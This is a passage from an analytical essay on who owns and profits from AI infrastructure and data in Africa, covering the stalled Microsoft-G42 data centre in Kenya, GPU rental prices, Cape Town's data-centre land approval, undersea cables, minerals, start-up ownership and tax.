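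Her office has also been more willing to confront companies than to confront the government. It brought the first case against Worldcoin, but when the High Court voided the health deal, it joined the attorney general in asking for a delay. It may have had good legal reasons. But Maleche and colleagues want the same office to review and approve such agreements, which would protect patients only if it were willing to refuse a president.

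### How to tell whether the returns are fair

The first step for the health agreements is to publish them. The State Department told ProPublica that it expects to provide the documents in September 2027, almost two years after the first signing. Each health ministry could then log every American login, including the data viewed and the reason, and let an independent auditor read the log. If it showed officials checking malaria stocks and following outbreaks, most of the fears would look exaggerated. For specimens, the useful record would list the products that companies developed from them, the doses each supplying country received, and the price it paid.

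An experiment could test consent to a scheme like Worldcoin's. Half of the people who queue for a scan would get the usual offer, and the other half a plain account of the risks and a day to think about it. If nearly as many people in the second group came back for the scan as accepted it in the first, the original consent was probably better than the court believed. If most stayed away, the company had been relying on haste and people's need for cash.

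Researchers could compare similar collections of language data, some open and some under a community licence. For each one, they would need to count the products it led to, ask speakers how well those products work, and add up the fees that reached the people who made the recordings. Open collections would be the better choice if they led to many more good tools, while community licences would be better if the fees paid for recordings that nobody else would have funded.

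None of this establishes a fair price, but terms elsewhere offer a comparison. Psaki says the United States would never accept the data agreements if the roles were reversed. Companies also pay for access to medical records in rich countries, so a Kenyan negotiator could ask what an American hospital gets for similar records, how long the buyer may keep them and whether the hospital can cancel. If African countries get much worse terms for similar data, that would be strong evidence of unequal bargaining power.

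## Who owns the infrastructure and who earns from it

A fair price for data depends partly on what other people earn from it, which is hard to find out. When a Nairobi clinic pays for advice from an AI model, the developer keeps some of the money and pays some to a cloud company, which keeps a share and spends the rest on buildings, electricity and chips. Few of these companies publish their income by country, so nobody can say exactly what share of Africa's AI spending stays in Africa, but it is easier to find out who owns the infrastructure at each stage.

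| Layer | Main owners | What can stay in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, which designs them; TSMC makes them in Taiwan | Import taxes |
| Data centres | Equinix and Digital Realty of the United States, Cassava, Airtel's Nxtra | Rent, wages, electricity bills, some tax, and profit if the owner is African |
| Undersea cables | Google, and a consortium led by Meta | African partners' share of the income |
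| Cloud services | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Huawei | Sales tax, fees to local resellers |
| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | Sales tax |
| Applications | A mix, from Penda and Safaricom to California's Branch and Tala | Wages, tax and the profits of local owners |

Africans own more of the applications than of the infrastructure they run on, though this is not always clear from company names. The American company Digital Realty owns most of Teraco, a South African data centre operator. It also bought iColo, which ran data centres in Kenya, and opened another Nairobi site in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). Nxtra, which is building a much larger centre outside Nairobi, is part of Airtel Africa, and India's Bharti Airtel controls Airtel Africa.

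AIthropology Lab reports that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and about 409 megawatts of working data centre capacity. That capacity is 0.6% of the world total, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). But a country with more data centres doesn't necessarily earn more from them, as three projects in Kenya and South Africa show.

### Cassava and the price of an hour

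Cassava, Strive Masiyiwa's company, launched its Nvidia-powered site in South Africa in March 2026. Cassava is the best example of an African-run firm in the lower layers, but much of its spending leaves the continent immediately. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the product, has been around 70% or more in recent years. If Cassava buys $100 million of Nvidia equipment, Nvidia keeps roughly $70 million and most of the rest goes to factories in Asia. South Africa gets at most import taxes from the purchase. Cassava earns money later, when it rents out the machines.

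In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 chip for an hour cost about $13.55 in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to Sarah Rees of Signwl, a company that tracks these prices. In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), she attributes the higher price in Africa to limited supply and high energy costs.

Electricity can't explain much of the $6.23 hourly gap between the two prices. Rees says a training chip can draw more than 1,200 watts, so it uses roughly 1.2 kilowatt-hours an hour. Even if cooling doubles that and power costs a steep 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill is 72 cents an hour. Most of the gap must come from scarcity, expensive loans or machines that stand idle for part of the day.

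If scarcity is the main cause of the premium, the extra money goes to whoever owns the machines. An African owner would keep that money on the continent, but African researchers and start-ups would be paying it. Cassava would help them more by adding enough machines to bring the price down, even though its profit on each hour would shrink.

Cassava also needs reliable power, but Awonusi doesn't say whether it has a private deal like Teraco's, an arrangement called wheeling. Whether the public gains from wheeling depends on the fee operators pay to use the national network. Other customers benefit from a stronger network if the fee covers the operators' share of new lines, but they pay for the lines themselves if it is too low.

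### Why the Olkaria data centre stalled

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's digital ministry agreed to sign a letter of intent. G42 said it would arrange an initial $1 billion for a package that included a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, running entirely on geothermal power. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would operate from the data centre within 24 months of the final contracts.

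Kenya promised to use the centre for public services and to introduce a "cloud-first" policy that would encourage ministries and state companies to move their data and computing to the cloud. Until the centre was ready, officials would work on using cloud services from the United Arab Emirates. The companies offered AI training for all government employees, support for start-ups and a language model in Swahili and English, which G42 was already training in the United States.

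The data centre would have started at about 100 megawatts and might have grown to 1,000, Data Center Dynamics reports. Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts, and demand peaks near 2,400. In 2026 Ruto said that switching on the centre would mean having to "shut off power for half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

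He had a point about the full campus, which would have taken a third of the country's capacity and pushed peak demand about 400 megawatts above what Kenya can generate. But the first phase needed only about 4% of peak demand. The state's power company has more than 700 megawatts of geothermal plant in the Olkaria area, although other customers already use that power. A shortage of electricity explains why the campus couldn't grow quickly, but it doesn't adequately explain why nobody built the first phase.

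According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya's government to commit to paying for a certain amount of data center capacity every year, and the talks broke down when the government couldn't offer as much as Microsoft requested. Kenya's Treasury had already withheld its approval of the project. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state's investment agency, said the guarantees would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment.

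The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that the companies asked the Kenyan government to commit to buying capacity because Kenyan businesses alone couldn't fill such a large facility, and because lenders increasingly want guaranteed income in riskier places. One industry report put the live load of all East Africa's data centres in 2025 at 30 megawatts, less than a third of the first phase planned at Olkaria.

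The data centre at Olkaria would have needed the Kenyan state as a steady customer, rather than itself being the steady customer that makes a new power station affordable. If the state had guaranteed $50 million a year, for example, and its ministries had used only $20 million worth, taxpayers would have paid $30 million for idle machines. If demand had boomed, Microsoft and G42 would have kept the profits, unless the contract gave Kenya a share. The real figures are secret, but Kenya was probably right to refuse a guarantee that left it with the losses and no claim on the gains.

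Refusing also had a downside. In April 2026 Microsoft announced $329 million of new spending on its cloud services in South Africa, which already has many private customers for them. A country with little demand has to offer more to attract the same company.

The Kenyan project has not been formally cancelled. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a ministry official says talks continue, and that the parties have discussed a 60-megawatt version with a local developer, EcoCloud. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a proposal by the Greek company Amaco Energy Group for a $1.5 billion AI centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid. That would avoid the power shortage, but it would not increase anyone else's electricity supply in the city unless the contract required it.

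### Cape Town's vote on an unknown quantity

Equinix says it has bought 327,000 square metres of land beside Cape Town's airport. On 14 July 2026 the city's planning tribunal voted four to one to approve land-use rights that would allow two data centres there, together covering more than 120,000 square metres. The application did not include a figure for water use or details of the electricity supply, according to allAfrica's *Two Giant Data Centres Secure Initial Green Light* (2026).

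Wally Johnstone, who cast the vote against, said he couldn't support a project of this size without knowing how much water and power it needed. The other four members thought the developer could settle that later, in a site development plan.

The Housing Assembly, a Cape Town social movement, and Foxglove, the British charity that also supports Facebook's former moderators, appealed against the approval on 6 August, and their appeal suspended it. Their lawyer, Kimal Harvey, says an official could approve the later plan without giving residents a right to object or appeal. He also says the appeal is the only reason the developer has disclosed as much as it has, Broughton reports in *Appeal Against Cape Town Data Centre Heard Behind Closed Doors* (2026). An advisory panel heard the case on 2 December and barred the press. It will send a recommendation to the mayor, Geordin Hill-Lewis, who then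 has 90 days to decide.

The two centres would need between 160 and 174 megawatts, according to Daily Investor, equal to about two-fifths of the data centre capacity now operating in Africa. Campaigners compare this to the grid power of 250,000 households. The comparison is fair if the centres run at full capacity all year, since that works out to about 6,000 kilowatt-hours per household.

The water figure is much weaker because it depends on how the centres would be cooled. The objectors' lawyers calculated 4.4 billion litres a year, or about 12 million a day, by assuming that the centres would cool their machines by evaporating water. Cape Town uses very roughly 900 million litres a day, so the centres would add a little over 1%. But Equinix says it would cool with dry air, which needs almost no water but more electricity. If that is right, the 4.4 billion is far too high, and electricity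 use would be the bigger concern. Before voting, the tribunal could have asked which cooling system the developer meant to use.

Equinix says it has no immediate plans to build and hasn't applied for planning permission, but Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the firm Planning Partners applied for the land rights on the company's behalf. Equinix calls the site a "long-term land bank". According to allAfrica's *Data Centre Deal* (2026), the new rights would stay with the land permanently, whether or not anyone builds. Land usually becomes more valuable when its owner is allowed to do more with it, so the holders could profit from the vote without creating jobs or serving customers.

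Obinna Isiadinso, who leads on data centres at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, argues that protests shouldn't stop Africa from building capacity it badly lacks. He is right about the shortage, but the developer could have stated its expected peak power demand and cooling method in a page or two, which would hardly have delayed a company that wasn't planning to build yet. The site is meant to serve all of sub-Saharan Africa, but the demand for power and land would fall on Cape Town, so the city's residents have a stronger claim than most future customers to be told first how it would affect them.

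The appeal has already changed something. Cape Town's deputy mayor has confirmed that the city is writing new guidelines for large data centres.

### Cables and minerals

Google owns Equiano, an undersea cable that runs from Portugal down Africa's west coast to South Africa. Meta leads the group behind 2Africa, a cable that circles the continent. In a paper summarised by the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane call the two projects a new frontier of digital colonialism. They object that the companies planned the cables without consulting affected communities, and want African states to have authority to regulate them.

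The foundation adds that the projects let the two companies own infrastructure carrying up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic. This campaign figure may describe undersea cables in general better than these two cables, because cables of all owners together carry nearly all traffic between continents. African companies also own part of 2Africa, whose members include South Africa's MTN and Telecom Egypt.

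More cables usually make wholesale internet capacity cheaper, which helps users. Google and Meta can afford to sell capacity cheaply because they earn from advertising once people are online. Their power comes from deciding where a cable lands and on what terms others connect. Regulating access would therefore help African internet providers more than renaming Google's Equiano cable, which the paper also recommends.

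Africa earns far more from minerals than from AI services, but only a small part of its mineral income comes from AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt. Chinese companies own many of the largest mines, and most of the cobalt is refined in China. Data centres use some cobalt in backup batteries, but electric cars and phones use much more. Tantalum, which Congo and Rwanda produce, is more important than cobalt for electronics in general, and copper from Congo and Zambia is used in wiring everywhere.

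Congo has more bargaining power over cobalt than any African state has over chips, because buyers can't easily find as much elsewhere. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, partly to raise the price. A higher price can bring in more money for the state and the mine owners, but the people who dig the cobalt may not benefit.

### Who owns the start-ups

The $1.25 billion that African AI start-ups have raised since 2019 works out at about 0.2% of the worldwide total.

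Some of the companies that investors call African are also legally foreign. Founders who want American investment often register a parent company in the US state of Delaware, because investors know its laws and courts. The staff and customers may all be in Lagos, but the Delaware parent owns the shares and would receive most of the money if the business were sold. I know of no good count of how many AI companies specifically are set up this way.

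InstaDeep is the best-known case of a foreign company buying an African AI company. Two Tunisians founded it in Tunis in 2014, and it later moved its headquarters to London. The German drug company BioNTech bought it in 2023 for £362 million, with up to £200 million more if InstaDeep met certain targets. BioNTech now gets the profits, but Tunisia gained experienced engineers and founders with money to invest, which may be worth a lot in the long run.

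Foreign registration can still be a sensible choice. If the founders had insisted on a Tunisian company and failed to raise money, Tunisia would have earned nothing from the company. Governments that want more start-ups to register at home will have to make contracts as easy for investors to enforce there as in Delaware.

### What foreign powers want

American officials saw the Olkaria deal as a way to counter Chinese influence in East Africa. The United States and the Emirates both helped draft the letter of intent. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati company agreed to end its Chinese investments and remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The Kenyan deal was the two companies' first joint project. The United States stood to benefit if an American cloud service gained customers and the region relied less on Huawei.

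The Emirates want customers too. G42 hopes to become a leading AI cloud provider outside the Gulf, which would give the country income that doesn't depend on oil. It also gains standing in Washington as a partner that has given up Chinese technology. G42 has announced large projects in the United States, France and Italy, so a stalled deal in Kenya probably matters much less to the company than to Ruto.

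China's aims are easier to infer than to document. The loan for Ghana's e-government platform paid for work by Huawei, so the lender earned interest and Huawei gained a contract and a likely repeat customer. Chinese firms also have large mining interests to protect. China could have these commercial interests without wanting control over African politics, though a government that depends on Chinese loans and equipment may hesitate to oppose China.

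African governments can use this rivalry by asking each bidder to improve its offer, which works best before they sign a contract. A cloud-first policy followed by a move to Azure would have left Kenya dependent on one supplier and facing a large bill to switch.

Political timing also discourages careful bargaining. Semafor warns that governments often rush to announce such deals so they can show a success at a summit. Ruto and President Joe Biden both benefited from the 2024 announcement, long before anyone had agreed who would pay if the machines went unused.

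### Jobs, tax and access

Jobs are the weakest benefit governments get. Once built, a large data centre usually employs dozens of permanent staff, or at most a few hundred. In April 2026, Sama cut more jobs in Nairobi than most data centres provide.

Microsoft's engineers in Nairobi may have been worth more to Kenya than the planned building. When the companies announced the Olkaria deal, Microsoft's development centre in the city had 500 employees, and its developers were to mentor local start-ups. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that staff heard in October 2026 that the centre would close its engineering operations. Skilled engineers can start companies, so some of that benefit may survive the closure.

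How much tax the state collects depends heavily on exemptions. Nxtra's new 44-megawatt data centre is at Tatu City, a special economic zone near Nairobi. Companies licensed to operate in such a zone pay 10% tax on their profits for the first ten years, instead of the usual 30%. If Nxtra has a licence and makes a $10 million profit in a year, the state collects $1 million instead of $3 million. The lower rate is a good deal for the state if Nxtra would otherwise have built in another country, but it needlessly reduces tax revenue if Nxtra would have come anyway.

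Access to computing has the greatest potential, because local machines can shorten delays and keep sensitive records in the country. But local service isn't necessarily affordable. Africa Confidential reports that only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need. Governments could negotiate a fixed number of cheap computing hours for universities and hospitals, which would cost operators little if the machines would otherwise be idle.

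### Four cents a consultation

At the Kenyan clinic trial's price of $0.04 per patient, a million consultations would bring OpenAI about $40,000. Kenya has taxed foreign digital companies at about 3% of their local sales since the end of 2024, so it could collect roughly $1,200 of that, not counting VAT. If every Kenyan had one such consultation annually, OpenAI would receive a little over $2 million a year.

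Clinics and patients could gain much more than the foreign company that owns the model. If the trial's saving of 15 cents on antibiotics per consultation held up, a million consultations would save $150,000. The company would receive a $40,000 fee, and most of the gain would stay in Kenya. If the tool did not help, the clinics would lose the fee plus the cost of the software and staff time.

At this low price, clinic advice for the whole country would bring in about 0.2% of what the companies planned to invest at Olkaria, so a data centre there would depend on banks, ministries and foreign customers with far larger needs.

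Running the service in Africa would change how the money is split. One rented chip could probably handle a million consultations a year with a mid-sized open model. At the African price of $13.55 an hour, renting it all year would cost about $119,000, or 12 cents a consultation, compared with 6 cents at the world price. An African operator might keep part of the extra money, while clinics would pay three times as much. Some clinics might accept that to protect patients' records, but a clinic that only wants a cheap second opinion would be worse off.

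By comparison, a million phone loans of 1,000 shillings each, at M-Shwari's 7.5% fee, would bring lenders 75 million shillings, or about $580,000, before defaults and other costs. Kenyan companies would keep much of this, but the borrowers would pay more than fourteen times as much as the clinics, and somebody borrowing for an emergency can't shop around.

Users tend to keep most of the gain when they can change supplier. Penda's clinics send notes to a model and get text back, so if OpenAI tripled its price, Penda could test a rival and switch within weeks or months. Owners do better when switching is difficult. A ministry that has moved all its records and software to one cloud may need years to move them again, and a state that has guaranteed payments must pay even if a cheaper service appears. Owners also do better when what they supply is scarce, as Nvidia's margin shows.

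Clinics could still lose their good position. A company may charge little at first to win customers, and a health ministry that built one supplier's model into every clinic would find it harder to switch than a chain of 16 clinics would. The ministry could protect itself by requiring software that works with several models and by testing a second model every year.

### What contracts and accounts would show

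Awonusi wants governments to publish the electricity, water, land, tax and guarantee terms of every large data centre. Data centres have no equivalent of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which member governments, including those of Ghana, Nigeria and Congo, publish what mining and oil companies pay them and are supposed to publish new contracts.

The draft guarantee is the useful document for judging the Olkaria deal because it sets out the yearly sum, the number of years and any share of the profits for Kenya. The Treasury may have turned down a reasonable deal if the yearly sum was close to what ministries already spend on computing, but Okoth's warning was justified if it was several times as much.

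Cape Town could require every data centre applicant to state the site's peak electricity demand, cooling method, yearly water use and number of diesel generators before the first vote. The city should also publish what grid work the site would need and who would pay for it. Residents could then base their objections on these figures instead of their own estimates.

Cassava could publish figures on prices, idle hours and customers, the same ones that would help to judge Ghana's national centre. It would also help to know who owns the company's shares and where it pays tax. If its price fell towards the world average while the machines stayed in use, users would gain along with the owner. If the price stayed near $13 and many machines stood idle, local ownership would have done little for users.

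Cloud and model companies hold the most important figures, which are their sales, staff and tax in each African country. Year-old sales figures would reveal little to competitors, though the companies may object that rivals could exploit them. Even if the figures are never published, a tax authority could demand them privately, and it would then know whether a 3% charge raises too little or drives useful services away.
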